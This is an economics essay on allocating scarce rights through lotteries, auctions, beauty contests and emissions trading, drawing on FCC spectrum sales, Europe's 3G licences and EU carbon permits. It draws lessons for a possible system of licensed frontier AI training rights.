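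The lotteries were only partly to blame for the fragmentation. The FCC had divided the country into 734 markets, so companies would have had to combine licences under any allocation method. McCaw's largest gaps were New York, Los Angeles, Dallas and Philadelphia, where the FCC had awarded licences through hearings, and it filled them by taking over another company for $3.4 billion. Still, an auction could have let companies bid for neighbouring markets at the same time, whereas the lotteries gave adjacent markets to unrelated winners. Training rights would be easier to combine if they were defined as quantities of compute, because a developer could buy them from any holder.

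### The case for lotteries

Speed is the best argument for lotteries, at least over hearings. *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies* cites research that put consumers' yearly gain from the cellular licences of the 1980s at no less than ten times the producers'. If a licence is worth about ten years of profit to its owner, consumers lose as much from a year's delay as the licence is worth. The year that lotteries saved could therefore have been worth as much to the public as the revenue the government gave up. The true figure was probably lower, because the networks had few customers in their first years. An auction could have both saved the time and raised the revenue, but Congress did not allow one until 1993.

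Lotteries also removed most of the opportunity for favouritism, because officials did not choose the winners, but the checks after the draw left some room for it. After what RCR Wireless describes as a high-profile lobbying effort, Congress passed a law requiring the FCC to award licences to three lottery winners who had failed the foreign-ownership rules.

The lotteries let newcomers in, but most of them wanted the money and had no plans to run a network. McCaw, a newcomer that did plan to run one, had to pay for nearly everything it got. The lotteries may also have made auctions easier to introduce. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024), Paul Milgrom, an economist who helped design the later auctions, points out that American phone companies were already paying lottery winners for their licences. They therefore had little reason to oppose auctions, while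 established companies in Europe expected to get their licences for nothing. A government that gave training rights to the leading AI developers for free would create the same expectation and might find it hard to charge later.

### Drawing lots for a dangerous right

An incompetent mobile phone company could leave a town with poor service. With frontier training, one reckless or malicious holder could do enormous damage, so the average quality of the winners matters less than the chance that any of them is dangerous. Suppose that 5% of the entrants in a large, unscreened draw would misuse a training right or let someone steal the model. If the government draws 20 winners, the chance that at least one of them comes from that 5% is

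1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A determined group could raise its own odds by entering through many front companies, much as the cellular pools did.

Most winners of a similar lottery for AI training rights would have no data centre and would want to sell, and unrestricted resale would screen buyers no better than an auction with no safety test. Limiting the draw to developers that had passed a safety test would not solve this unless every buyer had to pass it too.

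Banning resale would be hard to enforce. McCaw got around the requirement to build first by becoming the winner's partner, and a developer that had failed the safety test could do the same. It could provide the chips and staff, leave the winner's name on the permit and keep a copy of the finished model. A regulator would have to test whoever controls the training run and the resulting model, whatever name is on the permit.

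## American spectrum auctions since 1994

In 1993 Congress authorised the FCC to auction spectrum licences. The agency had never run an auction before, and it held its first in July 1994. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, recalls that the complexity of the FCC's first proposal stunned phone companies, which hired academic economists who proposed many alternatives. The FCC chose a design based on suggestions by Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. Many other governments have since adopted versions of it, and Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 Nobel prize in economics.

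### How a multiple-round auction works

The FCC offers many licences at once and lets their prices rise over a series of rounds. Milgrom and the FCC (1999) describe these steps:

1. Each company files a short form naming its owners and the markets it wants. FCC staff check that the form is complete and don't compare business plans.
2. The company pays a deposit, which sets its eligibility, meaning the largest number of licences it may bid for at one time.
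3. In each round, companies submit sealed bids on as many licences as their eligibility allows. The FCC then posts the highest bid for each licence and a minimum for the next round, typically 5% or 10% higher.
4. An activity rule limits late bidding. A company is active on a licence if it holds the highest bid or makes a new one. In the simplest version, its eligibility in the next round equals its activity in this one.
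5. Bidding on every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bid on any of them.
6. Winners make a down payment and file a longer application, which others can ask the FCC to deny.

The activity rule prevents a company that has been bidding for ten licences from starting to bid for an eleventh near the end. Without the rule, companies would have reason to wait and watch, and the auction could drag on indefinitely. A company may withdraw a high bid, but if the licence then sells for less, the company owes the difference.

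The FCC sells related licences together because, if it sold them one after the other, bidders would have to guess what the later ones would cost. Suppose it has two identical licences for San Francisco, and three companies want one each. A licence is worth $10 million to company A, $8 million to B and $5 million to C. The FCC sells the licences one at a time, and A and B both expect the second to sell for $3 million. They stop bidding for the first at that price, and C wins it. A and B then bid against each other for the second, which A gets for $8 million.

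If the FCC sells both licences at once, a company that is outbid on one can switch to the other. The two prices rise together to about $5 million, C drops out, and A and B get a licence each. The government collects $10 million instead of $11 million, but the licences are worth $18 million to their holders instead of $15 million.

In 1990, New Zealand had made bidders guess by selling seven almost identical television licences in separate sealed-bid auctions. Each winner paid the second-highest bid for its licence. According to Milgrom, Sky Network TV paid NZ$401,000 for each of four licences, while a bidder that had offered NZ$401,000 for each of six won only one, for NZ$100,000. In one extreme case, a company that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. Consultants had forecast revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million.

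The multiple-round design works less well for licences that are worth more together than apart. Suppose two licences are worth $10 million to a bidder together, but either one alone is worth nothing. The bidder is leading on both at $4 million each when a rival bids $7 million for one of them. Matching the rival would push the bidder's total above $10 million, but giving up would leave it paying $4 million for a useless licence. Economists call this the exposure problem, and some later auctions have dealt with it by accepting bids for packages of licences. A developer that needed 10^26 FLOP for a training run and won only half of it would have the same problem, unless the rules let it state a minimum quantity.

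Large bidders can also hold prices down by bidding for fewer licences than they want. Suppose a company values each of two licences at $10 million, and its only rival wants one, which it values at $8 million. If the company bids for both, it pays $8 million for each and makes a $4 million profit. If it leaves one to the rival from the start, it gets the other for close to the reserve price and makes almost $10 million. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) lists this behaviour, called demand reduction, among the design's known weaknesses. It could be a serious problem in an auction of training rights, where a handful of developers would know roughly how much the others wanted. The government's revenue might then depend mostly on the reserve price.

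### Speed and revenue

In 1997 the FCC told Congress that the average time from application to award was 720 days for hearings, 412 for lotteries and 233 for auctions, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The FCC was defending its own programme, and the averages cover different services in different decades. They also leave out the time spent writing the rules. In 1999 the FCC said it normally took a year and a half to two years to go from proposing rules to collecting the money. Auctions were probably still faster, given the size of the gap.

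The early auctions raised some $20 billion, twice what the government had expected, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The Congressional Budget Office counted only $8 billion in receipts from 1994 to 1996, partly because some winners were paying in instalments. Kwerel and Strack put the total at over $32 billion from 32 auctions by February 2001, though this probably includes large bids for licences that a court soon returned to their previous holder. Auction revenue also lets a government tax less. The Academy cites estimates that each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 17 to 56 cents by discouraging useful activity.

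Revenue was only a secondary aim of the 1993 law, which told the FCC to promote efficient use of the spectrum and avoid excessive concentration. The law also bars the FCC from basing frequency allocations on expected auction revenue. Without this rule, the agency could raise more money by holding spectrum back or creating a monopoly.

The rule does not bind Congress, which increasingly uses auctions to pay for other things. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026) explains that the FCC's power to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023, after Congress failed to agree on a broader set of spectrum laws. A July 2025 budget law restored that power until September 2034 and requires the FCC to auction 800 megahertz of spectrum on a timetable designed to meet budget targets. The Congressional Budget Office expects the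 auctions to raise over $85 billion.

The FCC (2026) announced that the first sale under the restored authority ended on 23 June 2026, after 72 rounds with 17 bidders. Seven bidders won 200 licences for $3.57 billion. Up to $3.3 billion of the proceeds will cover money borrowed for other programmes. The next auction, of 160 megahertz in the upper C-band, is due by July 2027.

A government that came to depend on revenue from training rights would be tempted to sell more of them. That could defeat the purpose of the cap on frontier training, whereas selling more spectrum usually helps the public by increasing competition.

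### The winner's curse

Companies often have to bid without knowing what a licence is worth. If it has about the same value for all of them, and each makes its own error in estimating that value, the winner will tend to be whoever overestimated the most. This is the winner's curse. Suppose a licence is really worth $1 billion, and each company's estimate is equally likely to be $200 million too high or $200 million too low. With two bidders, at least one will be too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages

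0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = $1.1 billion

With five bidders, the highest estimate averages almost $1.19 billion. A company that pays its own estimate therefore loses money on average when it wins, and the average loss grows with the number of rivals.

Experienced companies can protect themselves from overpaying by bidding less than their estimates of an item's value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that inexperienced participants in laboratory auctions often fail to do so. Open rounds help because a company can see when others drop out and revise its own estimate. A seller can also publish what it knows about the item, which tends to raise bids by making them less risky.

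The value of training rights would be uncertain in the same way, because nobody knows how capable the next models will be or what customers will pay for them. An auction would also tend to favor developers that underestimated the harm they would cause, even if every developer lowered its bid by the harm it expected.

### NextWave and the C block

In the FCC's most troubled auction, bidders were unsure what the licences were worth and could buy them on easy credit. The agency had divided the frequencies for a new kind of mobile phone service into six blocks, labelled A to F. It reserved the C and F blocks for small businesses and other groups that Congress wanted to help, and let small businesses pay in instalments over the life of the licence. NextWave Personal Communications, a company formed in 1995 to bid in the C-block auction, won 63 licences with bids of $4.74 billion. *FCC v. NextWave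 and Artic Slope v. NextWave*, a brief that the Department of Justice later filed for the FCC in the Supreme Court, gives the agency's account.

Shortly after the FCC granted the licences in 1997, NextWave's parent company and other winners said the prices they had bid were making it hard to raise money. The FCC suspended their payments and offered several ways to restructure the debt. It would not let anyone keep a licence for less than the full bid, because it considered this unfair to the other bidders. NextWave filed for bankruptcy on 8 June 1998, the deadline for winners to choose an option.

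A bankruptcy court found that the licences had been worth only about $1 billion when NextWave signed its promissory notes, and let the company keep them for that amount. An appeals court reversed the decision. It reasoned that the FCC had chosen NextWave because the company was willing to pay more than its competitors, so letting it pay less would give the licences to a company that had not earned them. NextWave then offered to pay off the debt in a lump sum. The FCC refused, saying that the licences had been cancelled automatically when NextWave missed a payment deadline in October 1998. It auctioned the frequencies again and received bids of $15.85 billion.

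In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit overturned the cancellation, which left the new winners without their licences. The parties negotiated a settlement worth about $6 billion to NextWave, but it fell through. WilmerHale's *Finality in the Struggle Between NextWave and the FCC?* (2003) reports that the Supreme Court ruled for NextWave by eight votes to one. Bankruptcy law forbids an agency to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt company has failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. eWeek quotes Justice Scalia as writing that the FCC simply preferred to sell on credit and cancel licences instead of claiming collateral as a lender would.

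The FCC had told the Court that NextWave had served no customers in five years. After the ruling, NextWave sold much of its spectrum to large phone companies, which the FCC had excluded from the original C-block auction.

Easy credit attracts such bidders because a company that can walk away from a debt bears only part of its losses. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either $3 billion or $1 billion, with equal probability. A company that pays cash will bid up to the average, $2 billion. Another company pays 10% now and owes the rest later. If the licence turns out to be worth $3 billion, it pays. Otherwise it defaults and loses its deposit. At a price of P billion dollars, its expected profit is

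0.5 × (3 − 0.9P) − 0.1P = 1.5 − 0.55P

which stays positive until P reaches about 2.73. The company on credit can outbid the cash buyer by more than a third, and will then default half the time. A government that could take the licence back at once and resell it would lose fairly little. The FCC was still trying to take NextWave's licences back more than four years after the bankruptcy.

NextWave's conduct fits this model. It tried to escape the debt when the licences seemed to be worth $1 billion, and offered to pay in full once their market value was much higher. But it may just have been too optimistic in 1996, which would be consistent with the winner's curse.

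The FCC has since stopped selling licences on credit. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) gave winners about two weeks to pay 20% of their bids and another two weeks to pay the rest, and said the FCC would grant no licence before full payment. A winner that defaults owes any shortfall between its bid and the winning bid when the FCC resells the licence, plus 20% of the lower of the two bids.

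Requiring cash would not fully solve the problem for training rights, because a developer with too few assets to pay for its accidents could still outbid an equally capable but richer one that expected to pay for its own.

### Bidding to keep a rival out

Some companies want a licence mainly to keep it from a rival. Suppose a phone company has a market to itself and expects to earn $10 billion. If a newcomer gets a licence, the two will compete and earn $4 billion each. The newcomer will bid up to $4 billion. The established company has no use for more spectrum, but keeping the newcomer out saves it $6 billion, so it can outbid the newcomer and leave the frequency idle. Its bid reflects only this saving, called foreclosure value, and customers get neither a new service nor lower prices. Milgrom notes that only the value of useful services should count when judging whether a licence has gone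 to the right company, but companies also bid to keep rivals out.

A single established company has reason to outbid a newcomer whenever its profit without competition exceeds the two companies' combined profits with competition, which is often the case because competition lowers prices. With several established companies, each is tempted to let another pay to keep the newcomer out. If a newcomer values a licence at $2 billion and its entry would cost each of five established companies $1 billion, together they would lose $5 billion, but none of them would gain by paying $2 billion alone.

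Foreclosure is also harder when a government sells many small rights. If a training cap were 10^27 FLOP and a competitive run needed 2 × 10^26, a developer would have to buy more than 80% of the cap to be the only one training. A holding limit of 40% would rule that out.

### Spectrum caps, set-asides and discounts

The FCC set a holding limit of this kind, called a spectrum cap, on how much spectrum one company could control in any area. The cap also affected what companies lobbied for. Milgrom recounts that MCI, a long-distance phone company with no mobile network, wanted the FCC to sell nationwide licences. Mobile operators already held spectrum in parts of the country, so the cap would have kept them from bidding on a nationwide licence, and MCI might have bought one cheaply. Whoever sets a training cap could expect similar lobbying over the size and duration of each right.

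By 1999 more than three-quarters of Americans lived in markets with at least five mobile operators, according to the FCC, and the average monthly bill had fallen from $61 in 1993 to $39 in 1998. The FCC credited its auctions, but the extra licences probably mattered more. The agency had previously issued only two cellular licences in each market, and the spectrum cap stopped the existing operators from buying up the new licences.

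The FCC abandoned the cap in 2003 and began reviewing purchases case by case, looking more closely when a buyer would hold more than about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area. Mergers continued, and since T-Mobile took over Sprint in 2020, three companies have dominated the national market. Going from five equal companies to three equal companies raises the standard concentration index from 2,000 to 3,333. Keeping the cap might not have prevented this consolidation, since the FCC could have raised it. Larger networks may also have lower costs. But case-by-case review, unlike a fixed limit on every purchase, lets a company argue that its own merger deserves an exception.

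Besides reserving licences, the FCC has helped small companies through bidding credits, which are discounts on winning bids. With a 25% credit, a small company willing to pay $70 million can bid about $93 million. If a large rival values the licence at $100 million, the rival still wins but pays about $93 million instead of $70 million, so the credit raises revenue. If the rival values it at only $90 million, the small company wins and pays $67.5 million. The government then gets less than the $70 million the rival would have paid without the credit, and the licence goes to the company that values it less.

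RCR Wireless reported that small businesses had won 53% of the 4,368 licences auctioned by 1997. This count weights a licence for a small town the same as one for New York, so it is a poor measure of small companies' share of the market. It also includes licences that the winners later defaulted on or sold.

Discounts for small businesses give large companies a reason to bid through small ones. In an auction that began in 2014, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless claimed these discounts and won over 700 of the 1,611 licences. The FCC refused them the discounts after finding that Dish Network, a large satellite television company, in effect controlled both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum*, the two companies paid for some licences and defaulted on 197 others. They lost their court challenge in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined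 to hear the case in 2023. By then the FCC's auction authority had lapsed, so the frequencies stayed unused until the sale of June 2026. The dispute could have happened under any method that favoured small applicants, but the defaults show that valuable rights can sit idle even when the seller does not lend buyers the money.

### What the auctions left to other rules

Bidders had to be able to pay and be legally eligible to hold a licence. NextWave, for example, had to change its ownership structure to comply with limits on foreign investment. The FCC relied on competition and on conditions that applied to every licence holder, rather than judging which bidder would run the best network. Technical rules limited interference, and build-out duties required companies to extend service by set dates. Kwerel and Strack point out that a regulator can attach the same conditions to licences awarded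 by auction, hearing or lottery.

This approach suits interference because engineers can measure a signal at the edge of a licensed area, and the operator can reduce the transmitter's power. Regulators cannot measure the danger of a half-trained model as reliably, and nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it. Conditions on training rights would therefore have to prevent more of the harm in advance. The NextWave ruling would probably not stop an American regulator from enforcing such conditions, even against a bankrupt developer, because it protects a licence only when unpaid debt is the sole reason for revoking it.

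Lowering a cap on training after selling the rights could be expensive. In its 2017 incentive auction, the FCC paid television stations $10.1 billion to give up frequencies and sold most of them to wireless companies for $19.8 billion, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The sale more than covered the cost because the frequencies were worth more to the wireless companies than to the stations. A government that bought back training rights to cancel them would have nothing to resell. It could avoid this cost by selling rights that expire after a year or two, or by reserving the power to reduce them without compensation, though developers would then bid less.

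## Europe's 3G licences in 2000 and 2001: auctions beside beauty contests

In 2000 and 2001, most Western European governments awarded licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. They had agreed on the same frequencies and technical standard, so the licences were nearly identical. Some countries auctioned them, while others held beauty contests (merit reviews). Most analysts expected the licences to be worth roughly the same per resident everywhere, but auction revenue ranged from €20 to €650 per resident (Klemperer 2001, *How (Not) to Run Auctions*).

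| Country and date | Method | Licences | Bidders or applicants | Revenue per head | New entrants among winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, spring 2000 | Beauty contest | 4 | – | Low fixed fee | 1 |
| UK, April 2000 | Auction | 5 | 13 | €650 | 1 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | Auction | 5 | 6 | €170 | 0 |
| Germany, August 2000 | Auction | 6 | 7 | €615 | 2 |
| Switzerland, December 2000 | Auction | 4 | 4 | €20 | 1 |
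| Sweden, December 2000 | Beauty contest | 4 | 10 | Under €1 | 2 |
| Denmark, September 2001 | Auction, sealed bids | 4 | 5 | €95 | 1 |

Governments can also charge for licences awarded by beauty contest. Binmore and Klemperer (2001) point out in *The Biggest Auction Ever* that the Spanish company Telefónica paid almost nothing for its licence at home, while its consortium spent over $7 billion on one in Germany. The Spanish government then tried to impose large fees on winners who had already received their licences. France set its price in advance, at a level that would have raised €330 per head from four licences, but only two companies accepted it and the other two licences went unsold.

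### Thirteen bidders for five British licences

Binmore and Klemperer led the team of economists that advised the British government on its auction. When they started work in 1997, the government expected to have room for four licences, and Britain already had four mobile phone companies. These incumbents had customers, well-known brands and masts, so a licence was worth more to them than to a newcomer. In a rising-price auction, they could outbid any newcomer. Newcomers would foresee this and avoid the cost of preparing a bid, leaving four bidders for four licences and no competition.

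The economists therefore designed an "Anglo-Dutch" auction. Prices would rise until five bidders remained, and each would then submit a sealed bid. The four highest bidders would each win a licence and pay the fourth-highest bid. Since nobody could respond to a sealed bid, a newcomer that reached the last five would have some chance of beating an incumbent. In laboratory tests, the winners' combined valuations came within 2% or 3% of the highest possible total.

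The government never used this design, because engineers later found room for a fifth licence. There were four incumbents and each could win only one licence, so at least one newcomer was sure to win. The team switched to the multiple-round format that the FCC had used in America, and the government reserved the largest licence for a newcomer. Two incumbents agreed to let the newcomer's customers use their existing networks while it built its own. The government's bankers, whose fee depended on the number of bidders, spent more than a year looking for bidders.

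Nine newcomers joined the four incumbents when bidding opened on 6 March 2000. Nobody withdrew until the cheapest licence passed £2 billion, when five newcomers left in quick succession. NTL, a cable company, was the last to withdraw, at about £4 billion. After 150 rounds the five licences had raised £22.5 billion, compared with the £1 billion to £3 billion that the government's advisers had forecast in January.

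Under these rules, the price depended mostly on how much the strongest losing bidder was willing to pay. If only the five eventual winners had taken part, they could have bought the licences at the reserve prices, which totalled £0.5 billion. Better bidding rules could not have made up the lost revenue, so Binmore and Klemperer considered attracting entrants more important than the questions about bidders' information that dominate auction theory.

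The designers of Britain's 3G auction were judging their own work when they praised it, but the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent auditor, also praised the design in *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001). The report attributed more of the high prices to demand and timing. A lawsuit by two incumbents had delayed the auction until telecoms shares were at an all-time peak, which probably added billions to the total.

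TIW, the newcomer that won the reserved licence, paid £292 million per megahertz, while the incumbents paid around £400 million. If an incumbent would have paid the incumbents' rate for TIW's 15 megahertz, the government gave up about £1.6 billion by reserving the licence to get a fifth competitor.

### Joint bids and deterred entrants

The Netherlands copied the British design a few months later, although it had five incumbents for its five licences. Klemperer had warned in the Dutch press that newcomers would stay away. Strong foreign companies, including Deutsche Telekom and Hutchison, partnered with the incumbents instead of bidding against them, which Dutch competition policy allowed.

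The only independent newcomer, Versatel, stopped bidding after an incumbent, Telfort, threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. Telfort argued that Versatel knew it could not win and must be trying to raise its rivals' costs. The government took no action against Telfort, whose exclusion would have left five bidders for five licences and ended the auction immediately. The government had also promised to lower the minimum price of any licence that attracted no bids, so all but one of the bidders sat out the opening rounds and waited for the minimums to fall. The government had forecast almost €10 billion and received less than €3 billion.

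Switzerland did even worse. In the week before its auction, the field shrank from nine bidders to four, one for each licence, partly because the government allowed last-minute joint bids. The government postponed the sale for a month and tried to change the rules, but the remaining bidders successfully argued that the original rules were legally binding. They paid barely more than the reserve price, which the government had set at about a thirtieth of what British and German winners had paid per head. Britain had kept the right to cancel its auction if this happened.

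Some of the Swiss shortfall reflected falling confidence in 3G, but investors also thought the lack of competition mattered. Klemperer cites Roland Meeks's study of the share price of Swisscom, one of the winners. When the number of bidders fell from five to four, Swisscom's shares rose enough to imply a saving of €570 per head across the auction, give or take €320.

Bidders can also avoid competing after an auction has begun. Germany and Austria each offered 12 blocks of spectrum and let every company buy two or three. Suppose six companies hold two blocks each at €50 million a block. To win a third, one of them has to raise the price until a rival gives up, say at €400 million a block. It then pays €1.2 billion for three blocks instead of €100 million for two, so it gains only if the third block is worth more than €1.1 billion to it. If no company values a third block that highly, all six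 do best to stop at two.

The six Austrian bidders settled for two blocks each. Before the auction, Telekom Austria told reporters that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others behaved similarly, but would bid for a third if a rival did. Bidding stopped soon after it began, at €100 per head. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom pushed prices almost to British levels and then settled for two blocks, a choice that Klemperer finds hard to explain as profit-seeking.

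Sealed bids would make it harder for a few large developers to divide a training cap in the same way, because none of them could see a rival break the understanding in time to retaliate.

Denmark's sealed-bid auction in 2001 succeeded even though confidence in 3G had collapsed. Denmark had as many incumbents as licences, four of each, and that same match had ruined the Dutch auction. The government kept the number of bidders secret and charged every winner the fourth-highest bid. A newcomer beat one of the incumbents, and revenue was almost double what most analysts had expected.

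### Sweden's contest for the best promise

Sweden's regulator, the National Post and Telecom Agency (PTS), concluded that Swedish law did not allow an auction. It charged each winner 100,000 kronor (about $10,000) plus 0.15% of annual turnover, according to the BBC. In return, it wanted them to quickly build networks that reached nearly everyone.

In *3G Mobile Policy*, Hultén, Andersson and Valiente report that PTS first tested whether each of the ten applicants had the money, technology, business plan and expertise to carry out its proposal. Those that passed then received points for the coverage they promised by the end of 2003, 2006 and 2009. They earned one point for every 10,000 residents covered and one for every 30 square kilometres, up to a limit, so applicants could calculate their own scores.

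Five applicants failed the first test, including, to general surprise, Telia, the former state monopoly, which had half of Sweden's mobile customers. Telia planned to spend 6.8 billion kronor on 4,100 base stations. PTS decided that this would leave the signal too weak and data speeds too low, and that Telia needed three times as many stations in the countryside. HI3G, a newcomer controlled by Hutchison, proposed 20,184 stations for 36.9 billion kronor and passed. PTS did not object to plans by HI3G and Europolitan, a Swedish operator, to build 700 stations a month.

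In the second stage, Europolitan, HI3G, Orange and Tele2 each promised to cover almost the whole population by the end of 2003 and scored the maximum of 3,977 points. Telenordia promised 98%, scored 3,940 and lost. If a fifth applicant had matched the four winners' promise, all five would have tied, and the regulator could not have used the points to choose between them.

The difference between the fourth and fifth places was therefore two percentage points of promised coverage, three years in advance. In general, an applicant gains by exaggerating if

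(p₁ − p₀) × V > p₁ × e × F

where V is the value of the licence, p₀ the chance of winning with an honest promise, p₁ the chance with an exaggerated one, F the penalty for falling short, and e the chance that the regulator imposes it. Telenordia's more cautious promise had no chance against four perfect scores. If an honest promise is sure to lose, p₀ is zero and the condition becomes V > e × F. Exaggeration then pays unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the value of the licence.

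The licences required each winner to cover 8.86 million people, or 99.98% of the population. In 2002 Orange asked to cover only 8.3 million and to have until the end of 2006, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Its reasons included slow permits for masts, a lack of equipment, weak financial markets and virtually no demand, according to IT World Canada. PTS refused, and also refused a request for two more years from Vodafone, Europolitan's owner. Orange gave up its plans for a Swedish 3G network. In January 2004 a joint venture of Telia and Tele2 agreed to buy Orange's licence, according to RCR Wireless News' *Swedish 3G license holder takes on second license* (2004). The venture already used Tele2's licence, so Telia, which PTS had rejected, now owned half of a business that was about to control two of the four licences.

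Mobile Europe reported that the remaining operators also asked PTS for permission to transmit weaker signals so that they could build fewer sites. They cited environmental and cultural concerns rather than cost. PTS had rejected Telia's application partly because its signal would be too weak.

PTS could have ordered the operators to meet their commitments under threat of a fine, and in some circumstances could have revoked their licences. Larsson (2008), in *Non-Legal Aspects of Legally Controlled Decision-Making*, found that the operators took twice the agreed time to reach the promised coverage and that PTS imposed no sanctions. Revoking a licence would have left customers with fewer networks, and a large fine would have taken money from companies that were already struggling to build. The operators could also blame slow permits, which made it hard to tell whether they had been unlucky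 or had never expected to keep their promises. Bjuggren (2005) considers the credibility of such promises a key problem with beauty contests.

One remedy would be to make every winner deposit a large sum and lose a fixed part of it for each percentage point of missing coverage. The regulator would then not have to choose a punishment later, when it had most reason to be lenient.

Sweden still ended up with very broad coverage. Britain required its winners to reach only 80% of the population by 2007, so Sweden may have gained from ambitious targets even though the operators met them late. The extra coverage may not have been worth the cost, since the last few percentage points were extremely expensive. Larsson notes that the target also became easier to meet over time, because it was a fixed number of people based on the 1999 population. As the cities grew, operators could reach that number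 without covering the most remote areas.

Late 3G coverage did little lasting harm, but security that a developer promised for a training run would be of little use if it arrived three years late.

### Fees, prices and investment

Phone companies and many journalists feared that customers would end up paying for the British licences through higher prices or slower networks. Binmore and Klemperer reply that the fee was a sunk cost. If a company charges price p, its profit is

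R(p) − C(p) − F

where R is revenue, C is the cost of running the network and F is the licence fee. Since F is the same whatever the company charges, the most profitable price is also the same. They imagine the government refunding the fees, with interest, ten years later. Companies would have no reason to cut their prices, and their shareholders would keep the money.

The argument does not apply to royalties. In an American experiment with oil leases, companies competed by offering the government a share of their revenue. A winner that had offered 80% would develop a field only if the revenue was more than five times the production cost, so most fields stayed undeveloped. Even fixed fees might raise prices indirectly, by making companies poorer and more willing to risk collusion. Binmore and Klemperer consider this effect small and worry more that regulators will accept the fees as an excuse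 for higher charges.

A fee can also reduce investment by using up cash or adding to debt. If a company could borrow at 8% before an auction but must pay 12% afterwards, it will drop a project returning 10% that it would have built without the fee. The National Audit Office found that the debts of Europe's main mobile phone groups had doubled or tripled during 2000. At British Telecommunications (BT), licences accounted for a third of a £27.9 billion debt, and most of the rest came from buying stakes in other companies.

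At least four of the five British winners had nevertheless arranged funding for their networks by the summer of 2001, and the auditors found no strong evidence that the fees would hurt the wider economy. The auditors were writing before any of those networks had opened, so they could not compare actual prices or coverage. Klemperer also cites an analysis by Cable, Henley and Holland of share prices around the British auction, which found no sign that investors were surprised by the auction prices or thought the winners had overpaid. Those share prices reflect what investors believed near the top of a boom, and BT and Vodafone later said they had paid too much.

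Sweden's operators paid almost nothing for their licences but still missed their deadlines and complained about finance, so low fees did not guarantee investment. But Sweden is only a partial test of the effect of fees, because Orange, one of its licensees, had also bought a British licence for £4.1 billion, and France Telecom had bought Orange for over $40 billion. As Binmore and Klemperer note, the country that holds an auction keeps the revenue, while any effect on investment can spread to other countries. British fees may therefore have slowed construction in Sweden. Comparing Telefónica's prices in Germany and Spain could test the sunk-cost argument, but comparing its investment in the two countries would miss any harm its debts did in both.

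Vodafone and Hutchison told the auditors that the high fees gave them an extra incentive to launch quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the sunk-cost argument, under which past payments should not affect later decisions, but managers may want to show shareholders that the money was well spent. Faster launches were good for phone customers, but a developer that felt the same pressure after buying a training right might cut its safety tests short.

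### What else differed between the countries

European telecoms shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions, and by almost half again before the Danish one. Klemperer adjusted for this by comparing revenue per head with a share index. Britain, Germany and Denmark did much better than the index predicted, while Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands did worst. Nine auctions provide only weak statistical evidence, but the timing of the German auction supports the comparison. It came a month after the Dutch one and raised more than three times as much per head, so falling share prices cannot explain the poor Dutch result.

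Market size and licence terms also varied. Analysts valued licences in small countries slightly less per head and those in central countries slightly more, so Switzerland's location should have helped it. The British licences ran until 2021, while Sweden's ran until 2015 and had a much tougher coverage requirement. These differences could explain a small gap in revenue, but they are unlikely to explain why Britain raised more than 30 times as much per head as Switzerland. Sweden's revenue doesn't show what its licences would have fetched at auction, because companies could not bid for them.

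The earlier auctions also affected the later ones. In Britain, nobody knew which newcomers were strong, so nine of them bid. Companies learned from the bidding who could afford to win, and the weaker ones then stayed out of later auctions or teamed up with stronger companies. No later auction attracted more than seven bidders. If a government sold training rights every year, developers would learn about each other in the same way, and a competitive first sale would be a poor guide to later ones.

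## Emissions permits: from free allocation to auctions

Some governments sell emissions permits nearly every working day, whereas phone licences are sold years apart. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, reports in *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) that the EU held 213 auctions of carbon permits in 2025. An average of 24 bidders took part in each, and ten companies bought almost 90% of the permits over the year. This concentration matters less than it would in a phone auction, because many of the buyers are banks and traders that supply permits to the power stations and factories that need them. Trading in permits and in contracts based on them came to about 23 times the quantity auctioned, so if an auction price fell well below the market price, another trader could bid a little more and resell immediately.

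These auctions are part of a cap-and-trade system. The government caps total emissions, issues permits that add up to the cap, and requires each polluter to hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. Polluters may trade permits with each other. Most plans for trading compute follow this model, since compute also comes in units that any developer could use.

### A cap with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each emit 100 tonnes. The government sets a cap of 120 tonnes and gives each company 60 permits, so together they have to cut 80 tonnes. A can cut its first tonne for about €1, its second for €2, and so on. B has older equipment, so its first tonne costs about €3, its second €6, and so on.

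If the companies cannot trade, each cuts 40 tonnes. This costs A €800 and B €2,400, and B's last tonne costs €120 while A's costs only €40. With trading, B pays A to cut more, until the last tonne costs both of them the same. If A cuts a tonnes and B cuts b, then

a = 3b and a + b = 80

so A cuts 60 tonnes, B cuts 20, and a permit costs €60. A sells 20 permits to B for €1,200. Total emissions are still 120 tonnes, but the cost of the cuts falls from €3,200 to €2,400, and both companies are better off than without trading.

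The government could also have given all the permits to A, or auctioned them.

| First allocation | A emits | B emits | A pays for permits | B pays for permits | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 free permits each | 40 tonnes | 80 tonnes | −€1,200 | €1,200 | €0 |
| 120 free permits to A | 40 tonnes | 80 tonnes | −€4,800 | €4,800 | €0 |
| All 120 auctioned | 40 tonnes | 80 tonnes | €2,400 | €4,800 | €7,200 |

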